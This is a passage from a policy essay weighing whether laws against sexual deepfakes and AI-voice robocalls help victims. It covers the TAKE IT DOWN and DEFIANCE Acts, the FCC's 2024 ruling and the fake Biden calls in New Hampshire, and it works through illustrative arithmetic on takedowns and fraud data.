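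The spam campaign also had motivated plaintiffs in software companies, which could afford investigators and recognize their own products. The victim of a sexual deepfake seldom knows which site made it, but this matters less than it seems to, because a test purchase doesn't require a victim. A regulator or a charity could buy a few images of a consenting adult, get the bank's details from the transaction and complain, for a few tens of dollars each time. So far, nobody has had the job of doing this every week.

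General-purpose tools are a bigger problem for the argument. In February 2026, a coalition of internet safety groups called for a complete ban on nudifiers, arguing that they have no good use, which makes them easy to define and refuse. But Mantzarlis also wrote about PixVerse, an app known for making videos of users hugging Jesus, which turned out to be making fake nudes as well. Grok, too, has many ordinary users, and no card network is going to drop X as it would a pirate pharmacy. When X limited its image feature to paying subscribers in January 2026, reporters found that anyone could still use it for free through Grok's website and app.

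An app store may have some leverage even there. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. A law's reach also depends on its wording. Tennessee's law covers tools *designed* to make sexual deepfakes, which would include a nudifier but probably not a chatbot. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of any image generator that someone *used* to make one, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards.

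If the trade argument is right, cutting off card payments and app listings should reduce the number of people using nudifiers, while forcing nudifiers off one web host should reduce it for only a few days. The fall should be largest among casual users and almost zero among the skilled makers on 4chan. It should last only as long as somebody keeps complaining, as it did with pirated software. If the objection is right, visits and sales across all nudifiers should return to normal within weeks of each action, whichever supplier it hits.

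### Help for victims while the fakes remain

A law that did not reduce the number of fakes could still help victims if they got the images taken down, won compensation, or found that police, schools and platforms treated what had happened to them as a crime.

The fullest recent statement of this view is *Mapping the Burden*, a 2026 Harvard white paper by Harlan, Jo and Crockett. They call removing the images the most fundamental form of relief and the thing survivors want most urgently. Without removal, they write, victims must either look for the images and see them again, or stop looking and not know where they are or who has seen them. Two legal scholars they cite, Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, call the result "social rupture", a lasting sense of vulnerability and loss of control that changes how people behave long after the abuse.

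Harlan and colleagues examined the report forms of seven platforms themselves, but they relied on other people's interviews for what survivors want, including a study by Refuge, a British domestic-abuse charity. Crockett also advises StopNCII.org, which helps people block their images from being posted. I still trust them on the main point, because I find it hard to imagine that many victims would rather leave the images up.

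Quick removal can reduce harm a great deal without preventing a single fake. Suppose people post 1,000 new fakes a day and each stays up for 30 days on average. At any moment there are

1,000 × 30 = 30,000 fakes online.

If platforms cut the average time a post stays up to 2 days, 2,000 posts are online at any time, 93 percent fewer than before, although people are making just as many. A researcher who counted new posts each week would find no change and might conclude that the law had failed.

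A law may also help by changing what people think is acceptable. The law professor Danielle Citron uses "intimate privacy" to mean the norms that govern access to people's bodies, desires and intimate lives. Sexual deepfakes break those norms, but their makers often don't see it that way. Harlan and colleagues cite research in which makers described the work as entertainment or a technical challenge. It is harder to defend that description when the work is a federal crime. Legal recognition may also matter to victims. Reddit's reporting menu lists non-consensual intimate media and the TAKE IT DOWN Act among its top-level choices, and Harlan and colleagues think this reassures survivors that others recognise the wrong and that the law covers it.

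The claim about norms is the hardest part of the view to test. Laws often follow a change in attitudes, so finding that more people condemn sexual deepfakes after 2025 would not show that Congress had persuaded them. Researchers could get better evidence by asking teenagers the same survey questions in places that passed laws at different times, though news of a federal criminal law reaches every state at once.

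### The DEFIANCE Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets prosecutors bring charges and lets victims demand removal, but it gives victims no right to sue the person responsible. The federal right to sue that Congress created in 2022 covers only real images. According to *Victory! Senate Passes DEFIANCE Act to Combat Sexual Deepfakes*, by NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, a woman can bring a federal claim if a former partner leaks a real photograph of her, but not if the image is AI-made.

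The DEFIANCE Act would close that gap. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association wrote it with members of Congress and survivors, as the group recounts in SVPA's *DEFIANCE Act Gains Momentum*. Its main terms, as summarised in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), are these:

- Victims could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it in order to share it. The defendant must have known that there was no consent or recklessly ignored the question.
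- Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits.
- Labelling the image as fake would be no defence.
- Victims would have ten years to sue, counted from the day they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.
- Courts could let them use a pseudonym and could order the defendant to delete the images.

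The terms about time and pseudonyms address real obstacles, since many victims learn of an image years after someone made it, and a lawsuit under the victim's own name would lead more people to look for it. The clause about people who request images would cover the customers on a forum like 4chan as well as the makers, if anyone could identify them.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). The House had still not voted by early December. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, had expressed support in January, according to SVPA, but never brought the bill to the floor. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote. "The laws aren't protecting us," she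 said, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again in the next one, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*.

### Recourse that few victims use

The strongest objection to the bill comes from the case Congress made for a different one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Background notes in the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk* describe the 2022 right to sue as "incredibly impractical" because lawsuits are slow and expensive, they may force victims to relive the abuse, and often nobody knows who published the images. All of these problems apply to deepfakes. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims have had "virtually no legal recourse", partly because they can almost never tell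 which site produced an image.

Suing the maker is more realistic when the victim knows him, as in many school cases. Elliston Berry, the Texas teenager who campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, was the victim of another pupil. But a fifteen-year-old can seldom pay $150,000. The nudifiers' owners have money but hide, and the people who share images on forums are mostly anonymous. The right to sue would most help the minority of victims who can name an adult with assets, and it might help them a lot. An order to delete the images could still help the rest, if they could find and afford a lawyer.

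The scale of the abuse is also a difficulty. Mantzarlis cites a survey for UNICEF in which the equivalent of 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. No court system will hear more than a small fraction of those cases. Harlan and colleagues note that stigma, self-blame and bad experiences with the police also keep many victims from coming forward. Some victims never learn that an image exists.

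The same arithmetic that makes quick removal look powerful shows how much depends on use. If victims ask for removal of only one fake in ten, and platforms take those down in 2 days while the other nine stay up for 30, the number online at any moment is

(100 × 2) + (900 × 30) = 27,200.

In this invented example, if a tenth of victims report, the number of images falls 9 percent from the original 30,000, compared with 93 percent if every victim reports. Halving the deadline from 48 hours to 24 would remove only another 100 images, while getting a second tenth of victims to report would remove another 2,800. On these figures, lawmakers who care about recourse should focus much more on how many victims can use the process than on shortening the deadline.

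This also makes the argument testable. If late laws help victims, a growing share of victims should report, the images they report should come down sooner and stay down, and some victims should win damages or deletion orders, even in a year when people make more fakes than ever. Report counts alone could not show this, so the test would be a survey of victims. If the objection is right, most victims in the survey would have done nothing or reported the images without result, and the few lawsuits would have come mostly from people who were already famous or well off.

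## The view that the laws do damage of their own

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act say platforms often cannot tell whether the people who request quick removal are victims, as its supporters assume. If a platform removes whatever anyone reports, it will also take down lawful pictures, and a count of removed deepfakes does not measure the harm to the people who posted those pictures.

The law professor Jess Miers makes the fullest version of this argument in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, published on Eric Goldman's blog soon after President Trump signed the Act. Miers accepts that NCII is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Critics make similar arguments about other deepfake laws. Judges have struck down some election laws on free-speech grounds, and xAI, which makes Grok, has sued over Minnesota's law against nudifying services. But the Take It Down Act's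 removal duty affects the most people's posts, and platforms must remove pictures without a judge reviewing them first.

### What the Act asks of a platform

The duty, in section 3 of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post. A person who appears in an intimate image, or someone authorised to act for them, can send a signed written request with enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that they believe in good faith there was no consent. The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

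The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act against platforms that fail to comply, and its guidance for businesses puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. A platform that removes a lawful image by mistake faces no penalty, and the Act protects it from lawsuits if it acted in good faith and the image appeared to be unlawful.

The Act has no penalty for sending a false request. It doesn't require senders to prove who they are, and it gives the person who posted the image no right to an explanation or an appeal. Congress left these safeguards out although an older law offered a model. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) also has platforms remove material on request, and Goldman compares the two:

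| | Copyright requests (DMCA) | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the material | The sender must identify its location precisely | "Reasonably sufficient" information is enough |
| Copies | The platform need not look for them | The platform must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| False requests | The sender risks a perjury charge or a lawsuit | No penalty |
| The uploader's side | The platform gains legal protection if it restores material after an objection | No procedure |
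| Ignoring a request | The platform loses a legal shield but may still win in court | The FTC can seek penalties |

The gap is smaller in practice than on paper. Goldman knows of no perjury prosecution for an excessive copyright claim and calls the right to sue over false claims "a complete failure". Copying the copyright law's appeal procedure would also hurt victims. It lets a platform restore material within about two weeks of an objection unless the sender of the takedown notice goes to court, so a victim of a sexual deepfake would have to sue to keep it offline. A penalty for lying in a notice would not put that burden on honest senders.

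### What a platform would do with a doubtful report

Suppose someone without an account reports a nude photograph on an image-sharing site on a Friday evening, signing with a name that doesn't appear near the picture. Goldman lists what the staff would have to work out by Sunday evening: whether anyone in the picture is identifiable, whether that person sent the request, whether the image meets the legal definition, whether the person consented, and whether the First Amendment protects the image anyway. They would have to repeat these checks for every copy, since a copy might be a still in a documentary. They could instead delete the image without making any of these checks.

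Some invented figures show why deletion is tempting. Suppose that 1 in 10 such requests is genuine, and that the FTC would penalise 1 in 100 of the platform's refusals of genuine requests. The average cost of leaving an image up is

0.10 × 0.01 × $53,088 ≈ $53.

Half an hour of a moderator's time costs perhaps $20 and may not settle whether the person consented. If deleting a lawful picture costs the platform $1 in lost goodwill, the average cost of deleting without looking is

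0.90 × $1 = $0.90.

The platform therefore deletes the pictures, removing nine lawful ones for every unlawful one. On these figures, deletion is cheaper than doing nothing unless fewer than about 1 request in 500 is genuine.

The answer changes if the platform doesn't fear the FTC. If the chance of a penalty is 1 in 100,000, the expected penalty for leaving the image up is about 5 cents, and the platform will ignore doubtful requests, including those from real victims. More enforcement therefore leads platforms to remove more images, both abusive and wrongly reported, unless lawmakers also make it riskier to file false requests or easier to check requests.

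Lawyers also disagree about what makes a takedown request "valid". *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, sets out two readings. A request may be valid once it contains the required information, or only if the image really is nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). The second reading gives a platform more room to refuse requests but leaves it more to investigate within 48 hours.

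National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) summarises a common criticism that the Act's shield for good-faith removals, combined with penalties for leaving images up, encourages platforms to remove too much. Goldman thinks the shield adds almost nothing, because American platforms can already remove nearly anything without liability. If so, repealing the shield would not fix the problem.

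Some abusive takedown requests are easy to catch, though. A moderator can see at a glance that a cartoon of a senator contains no nudity, but not whether a naked adult agreed to be shown on the site. If platforms look at posts even briefly before deleting them, most of their mistakes should involve lawful nudity, and most political satire should stay up.

### Errors and lies in copyright requests

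The best-known measurement of errors comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield sampled more than 108 million removal requests, almost all of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent, or more than 4 million requests, targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised questions about their validity.

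These are rates of flawed requests, some of which Google refuses. Companies using automated software sent most of the requests, so many of the flaws probably came from careless matching. Requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act should come mostly from individuals reporting particular pictures, and their error rate could be much lower or much higher.

Deliberate abuse of copyright removal requests is also well documented. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false request that briefly took down an article about a search-marketing firm. Lumen, the archive of removal requests that published *What's Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From "Crowdstrike"?*, has also reported signs of a coordinated campaign of fraudulent requests against articles about a Russian Olympian. These senders lied despite the threat of perjury, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. But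 they mostly wanted to hide news stories, which are hard to pass off as the intimate images that Act covers.

Nobody appears to have published a documented case of wrongful removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by early December 2026, more than six months after platforms' removal duty began. This is weak evidence that platforms are applying the Act correctly, because a user whose picture disappears may never learn that someone used the Act against it. A campaign to remove well-known political satire would probably have attracted attention by now, but the wrongful removal of an adult performer's photographs might not have.

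In *Hey Platforms*, which ran in Techdirt on the day the duty began, Stanford University researcher Riana Pfefferkorn urged companies to publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they later reverse. The Act doesn't require them to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposed the bill, has promised to watch for removals of lawful speech.

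### Consensual sexual images

Sex workers' advocates expect much of the harm from these laws to fall on sex workers. Decriminalize Sex Work's *Two Federal Bills Threaten Online Speech, Sex Work, and Digital Privacy* calls the Act a well-intentioned response to a real harm, but warns that sex workers are "often collateral damage in efforts to regulate the Internet". The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which led a court challenge to FOSTA-SESTA, argues that the 2018 package disproportionately harmed sex workers.

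One site's response to a different law, in Britain, is a more recent example of how sites may react to legal risk. On 6 November 2026 a British ban on some kinds of pornography came into force, with up to five years in prison for possessing or publishing it. Cole (2026), in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content*, reported that Clips4Sale, a site where performers sell videos, had hidden 392 of one British performer's 506 videos. She appears alone in them, talking to the camera. The site told performers that this was "a precautionary measure" and did not necessarily mean that their videos broke the law.

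Clips4Sale hid these videos even though it earns money from them, which suggests that the prospect of losing revenue doesn't always stop a cautious site from hiding content. But the British law carries prison sentences and bans whole categories of content, so it puts much more pressure on sites than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. Clips4Sale also hid the videos only from British customers and promised to restore those it cleared. Cole was writing on the first day of the ban, so the lasting loss may be smaller.

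Miers adds that the American law may protect performers less than other people. The crime of publishing NCII does not cover anything the person "voluntarily exposed" in a public or commercial setting. A prosecutor or judge could read that as excluding anyone who has ever sold such images, even if someone else leaked a private one. Miers also expects complaints against LGBTQ users, whose posts platforms already remove more often, and gives the example of a shirtless transgender person talking about surgery.

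The removal part has no such exclusion. A performer whose paid video is posted on another site without permission seems entitled to demand its removal, so the Act could help performers as well as hurt them.

### Services that cannot see the images

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, not the company that carries it. The Act excludes email and broadband providers but not private messaging or storage. Its definition of a platform mentions "messages", and the FTC's guidance lists messaging services among those the Act covers but doesn't mention encryption.

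In the Internet Society's *Fix the TAKE IT DOWN Act to Protect Encryption* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and other groups warned that encrypted services might be unable to comply. A company that cannot see an image cannot check a complaint about it or search for copies. It might drop encryption or scan pictures on users' phones before they are sent, which would expose everyone's messages, including those of victims. The groups asked Congress to extend the email exclusion to encrypted services, but Congress passed the bill without doing so.

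The Act's wording gives these companies some defence. It covers images "published" on a platform, which may not include private messages. It also requires only reasonable efforts against *known* copies, and a company could argue that it doesn't know about pictures it cannot see. No court has ruled on these points, and a company that doubts its chances might weaken its encryption without waiting for a ruling.

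### An enforcer with political aims

Critics often quote Trump's remark to Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". He has since fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, and the agency had only Republican commissioners when the removal duty began.

Goldman worries about how much power the duty gives such an agency. Even one missed image might justify a case, and every large platform will miss some, so the FTC can choose which company to pursue. It can also demand to see every request a platform refused and ask why. A company might remove more adult content to avoid an investigation.

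In *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* (Feiner, 2026), Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against NCII, worries that the Act will be "a paper tiger" against the worst companies and a weapon against unpopular platforms such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's owner is a charity, and the Act extends the FTC's powers to nonprofits for this purpose.

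The evidence on whether the FTC will enforce the law politically is mixed so far. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the agency sued a transgender-health nonprofit, a month after a federal court found that its investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. That case didn't involve intimate images, but it makes the fear of political enforcement more plausible. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the agency has picked more obvious targets. MLex (2026) reports that it sent warning letters in May to 12 companies offering nudifying tools. The FTC's chairman had also written to X, whose owner, Elon Musk, had worked for Trump's administration. The FTC has only sent letters, and does not appear to have brought a case under the act's removal requirements yet.

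### The reply from supporters, and from some critics

Slade Bond, a former Justice Department official, answered the free-speech objections in a memorandum to the House (Bond (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*). He argues that the Act is narrow because it borrows its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that lets victims sue. The definition covers certain kinds of nudity and sexual conduct, so it excludes an ordinary swimsuit photograph and the AI video of Trump kissing Musk's feet that Miers uses as an example. Miers accepts that such a video may not qualify, but expects platforms to remove it without checking.

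Bond also argues that the Act inherits the 2022 law's exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern. He seems to be wrong, because the Act borrows only a definition from the 2022 law, and his own footnotes place that definition in subsection (a) and the exceptions in subsection (b)(4). A coalition of digital-rights groups told senators in February 2025 that the removal part lacked the exceptions, according to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*.

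For commercial pornography, the omission matters less than the coalition suggested, because an honest removal request can only concern an image that someone published without consent. The omission is a bigger problem for news. If a politician sends explicit photographs to a woman who never asked for them, and she posts one as proof, he can truthfully state that he didn't consent to its publication. The removal part of the law, unlike the criminal part, has no exemption for matters of public concern. Goldman calls a version of this "the Anthony Weiner problem", after the congressman caught sending sexual messages.

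Bond's stronger argument is that NCII also silences people. Spencer Overton, a law professor, told a House committee that victims stop using their phones and social media accounts. Elliston Berry's mother testified that, under the old arrangements, Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove the fakes of her daughter, despite repeated requests. Bond concludes that these documented harms outweigh the "theoretical" harm to other speech.

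Some critics come close to agreeing. Pfefferkorn expects people to abuse the Act but sees "potential to do a lot of good", since many victims dread that anyone who searches for their name will find the images. Public Knowledge, another digital-rights group, welcomed the House vote while warning about privacy and speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative supports making NCII a crime, but withheld its support from the bill because of the removal provision, which, according to Gizmodo, it considers "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counterproductive for victims.

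Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, warns that misuse of the Act could hurt victims too, because false removal requests threaten both lawful speech and the Act's credibility as a response to abuse. Victims' requests also compete with false ones for moderators' time. Branum's employer, the Center for Democracy & Technology, had lobbied for changes to the bill, but she now wants platforms to do more than the law requires, with simpler report forms and more openness about their decisions.

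## Did AI-voice scam calls fall after the FCC ruling?

Nobody can show that AI-voice scam calls fell after the FCC's ruling of 8 February 2024, because there appears to be no published count from before that date to compare with later ones. The total number of robocalls barely changed between 2024 and 2025, and reported losses to online and phone fraud rose. The ruling also added little legal risk for scammers, because defrauding people by phone was already a federal crime.

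### What the ruling changed

Congress passed the TCPA in 1991 to reduce nuisance calls. With some exceptions, such as emergencies, the law bars callers from using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior consent of the person they call. Congress did not define "artificial". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) applied the term to AI voices because no person is speaking the words.

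A company that calls people with an AI voice therefore has the same duties as one that plays a recording. It needs consent before calling, and the FCC requires written consent for sales calls. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, and a sales message must also offer a way to stop further calls.

The FCC ruling regulates robocalls that use AI voices but does not ban them, although the FCC headed its press release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal". The law firm Wiley Rein pointed this out the next day in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). A pharmacy can still use an AI voice to remind customers about prescriptions if they have agreed to such calls.

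The ruling was less new than it looked. A federal appeals court had already said in 2023 that an artificial voice could be one generated by AI. The FCC suggested the same reading that November, and no commenter objected. The ruling mainly gave enforcers certainty. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the commission, said state attorneys general could now pursue the people behind such calls, and 26 of them had asked for the change.

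Legal certainty matters to a business that can be sued. Under the TCPA, a person can claim $500 for each illegal call they receive, and a court can triple that if the caller broke the law knowingly. A telemarketer who made 100,000 AI-voice calls without consent could owe between $50 million and $150 million.

Scammers already risk up to 20 years in prison for phone fraud, so a consent rule is unlikely to worry them. The FCC nevertheless predicted that the ruling would "deter negative uses of AI".

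### Whether it reaches a live scammer

The TCPA covers any call that uses an artificial voice, whether a machine dials thousands of numbers or a person dials one by hand. So the law may apply when a man calls a grandmother and uses a cloned voice to pretend to be her grandson.

In 2020, the FCC decided that the law still applied when call-centre workers used "soundboards", software that lets them play recorded clips instead of speaking. In 2024, it extended that reasoning to AI voices that interact with the person called. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), this means the rules apply even when a live agent controls the voice.

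That seems right if the man types sentences and the cloned voice reads them out. It is less clear if he talks into a microphone while software changes his voice into the grandson's. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the test is whether a real person is speaking in real time, and he is. But the ruling also covers technology that makes it seem as though the cloned person is on the line, which his software does.

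The answer would make little difference to the grandmother, because the man has committed fraud either way and she cannot sue someone she cannot identify. The FCC also argued that the consent rule gives people a reason to be wary of such calls, but that helps only if they can tell the voice is artificial.

| Type of call | Does the TCPA cover it? | What the ruling adds |
|---|---|---|
| A company plays an AI-voice sales message | Yes | Certainty that it needs consent |
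| An AI system holds a sales conversation | Yes | The company cannot argue that the system is equivalent to a live agent |
| A scammer types and a cloned voice reads the words | Yes, on the FCC's reading | A civil claim on top of a fraud charge |
| A scammer speaks and software changes the voice | Unclear | At most, the same civil claim |
| A political campaign plays a message to landlines | Yes, but the campaign may not need consent | Little |
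| Deepfaked colleagues appear in a video conference, as at Arup | No | Nothing |

### The fake Biden calls

The best-known case involving an AI-voice call began 18 days before the ruling. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wanted a fake recording of President Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's presidential primary. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician on 20 January 2024. The magician used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

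The message told voters to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would stop them from voting in November. Kramer included the word "malarkey" because Biden often says it. He also faked the caller ID to show the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a Biden write-in campaign. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, a company called Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 calls. Confused voters began calling Sullivan back.

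Investigators traced the calls quickly, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a faked number. An industry group that follows suspicious calls back from one phone company to the next identified Lingo Telecom as the carrier that had put many of them onto the network. On 6 February, two days before it released the ruling on AI voices, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also told all other U.S. phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours. Kramer admitted his part later that month, after the magician had spoken to NBC News.

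The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans faking a caller ID in order to defraud or harm people. Its staff checked 3,000 of the calls, and the commission started from its usual penalty of $1,000 a call and doubled it because of how serious the conduct was:

3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000.

The commission cited the misuse of AI as a reason for a heavier penalty, but the offence does not depend on what the caller says. Kramer would have broken the same law if he had hired a human impressionist and faked the same number.

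Lingo's case also concerned caller ID. American phone companies attach a digital signature to each call, vouching for the caller's right to use the number. Lingo had given the calls the highest grade of signature without checking. The FCC first sought $2 million, and in August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to verify its customers more carefully, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters*. Lingo had earlier complained that the commission was imposing new rules retroactively.

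New Hampshire prosecutors tried Kramer under state law on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reports that a jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025. Kramer told the jurors he made the calls to warn people about AI. He also argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the state had held it in defiance of the Democratic National Committee. The jury did not have to explain its verdict, so the acquittal may reflect the odd status of that primary more than any doubt about cloned voices.

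### The civil suit and the unpaid fine

The League of Women Voters and three people who had received the call sued Kramer and the companies in federal court. The FCC ruling hardly mattered in the suit, even though the suit included a TCPA claim and so was the most likely place for the ruling to have an effect. Kramer's message was a recording, and the TCPA had covered recorded voices since 1991, so the plaintiffs could make their claim without any ruling on AI.

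The companies argued that political campaigns may play recorded messages to landlines without consent, and the three voters had received the calls on landlines. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), the judge did not decide whether this exemption applied, because even exempt calls need a working way to opt out. Kramer's message told people to phone Sullivan if they wanted no more calls. In the TCPA discussion, the judge mentioned the FCC's ruling on AI voices only in a footnote quoting an FCC guide for consumers.

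The companies settled. Kramer never answered the complaint, so in October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended judgment against him on all four claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) sets out damages of $7,500 for each voter, which is $500 under the TCPA plus $2,000 under state election law, tripled because he acted knowingly. His acquittal did not prevent this, because civil claims require less proof than criminal charges and these came under different laws.

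The court entered judgment on 21 November 2025 and barred Kramer from running such schemes again anywhere in the country. He said he would not pay the $22,500 and had refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department for collection.

All three voters recognised the call as fake and voted. Nobody has established how many people stayed at home because of it, so the size of the harm is unknown even in the most closely investigated case.

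The case offers more support for pressuring phone companies than for punishing callers. Lingo agreed to pay and to change how it works, while Kramer had paid nothing almost two years after the calls. He was unusually easy to find, as an American who used his own email account and gave interviews about the calls. A fraud ring abroad would be much harder to find, but it would still need a phone company to carry its calls.

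### Lawsuits after *McLaughlin*

The ruling is more useful against companies that sell things by phone than against scammers, because customers can find the companies. The law firm Klein Moynihan Turco, for example, warns telemarketers about *Finley*, a private suit over AI-voice calls, and discusses it alongside the ruling. Cases like this may lead businesses to get consent, but they do not affect fraud unless the defendant is a fraudster.

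In June 2025 the Supreme Court reduced the FCC ruling's weight in private lawsuits. Many federal courts had treated the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding in those suits. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a dispute about junk faxes, the Court decided that trial judges must interpret the statute themselves, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) explains. They should respect the agency's view but can reject it.

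On 26 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* that spoken consent is enough for recorded sales calls, rejecting the FCC's requirement of written consent (Womble Bond Dickinson, *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*). A federal court in Maryland reached the same result on 20 March, according to JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC’s Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*.

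The core of the AI ruling looks safer because Congress put "artificial" in the statute. According to TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin*, a company could plausibly argue that an AI system making up its replies as it talks is not "prerecorded", but no company has a workable argument that an AI voice is not "artificial". Consumer lawyers also have an argument for keeping the detailed rules. The National Consumer Law Center's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC’s Power* notes that Congress told the FCC to write regulations under the TCPA and let consumers sue to enforce them.

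The weakest part of the ruling after *McLaughlin* is probably its extension to live callers. That extension depends more on the FCC's comparison with soundboards than on the words of the statute, and a judge could now find the comparison unconvincing. Such a decision would matter to a call centre whose staff use software to change their accents. The decisions about consent do not affect the scammer impersonating a grandson, because he never had consent, written or spoken.

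### Robocall totals

YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, counted 52.8 billion robocalls in the United States in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. Its twelve-month totals in 2026 were lower. YouMail does not separate AI voices from other recordings, and its total includes calls people want, such as appointment reminders.

The total number of robocalls is a poor measure of how many used AI voices. Suppose 1 robocall in 100 used an AI voice in 2024 (an invented figure), or 528 million calls. If the ruling had halved that number by the next year and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by 264 million, or 0.5 percent. The real total fell by about 300 million, or 0.6 percent. That could mean AI-voice calls halved, but it could also mean they doubled while other robocalls fell by about 830 million.

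Robocall totals are also a poor measure of most of the calls that worry families, because a scammer who clones a teenager's voice and calls one grandparent adds only one call to a total of more than 50 billion.

### Fraud complaints and losses

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, from the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, has the first count of complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364 in 2025, about 2 percent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all losses. The count covers chatbots that write emails and fake profiles as well as cloned voices, and investment scams made up 71 percent of the AI-related losses.

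Distress scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1 percent of the AI-related losses. That is surprisingly little given how much attention these calls receive, and the true figure may be much higher. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise that AI was involved, and people who lose a few thousand dollars to a fake grandson may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. Some victims may also wrongly attribute a scam to AI. Callers were impersonating grandchildren long before voice cloning, often by crying or mumbling, and a victim who has read about AI may now assume that it was used.

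The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot show a change after the ruling. It has three years of figures for some broader types of fraud against people aged 60 and over. The second type below includes grandparent scams.

| Complaints from people aged 60 and over (losses) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 3,517 ($180 million) | 4,521 ($208 million) | 8,628 ($413 million) |
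| Confidence and romance scams | 6,740 ($357 million) | 7,626 ($389 million) | 10,188 ($584 million) |

Both types grew after the ruling. Complaints about government impersonation rose 91 percent in 2025, compared with 37 percent for all complaints from this age group. These figures include scams by email and text message, so they do not show that AI calls increased, but they make it unlikely that the ruling greatly reduced impersonation fraud overall. The Federal Trade Commission's figure for impersonation losses also rose, but it has the same limits.

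The ruling did little to change a scammer's risks. Losses might have grown even faster without it, so a rise does not prove that it had no effect. But nobody has offered evidence that it slowed the growth.

### The companies that make the voices

The FCC's ruling puts duties on callers but not on the companies that sell voice-cloning tools, such as ElevenLabs, whose product was used to clone the voice in the New Hampshire calls. Consumer Reports tested six of these companies in 2025. Four, including ElevenLabs, only asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice, for instance by ticking a box. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made cloning without consent harder.

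A stronger check might have stopped the magician Kramer hired at short notice for $150. It would do less against a scammer willing to find and use a downloadable voice cloner. Company safeguards hinder casual users, and nobody has measured how many scam calls those users make.

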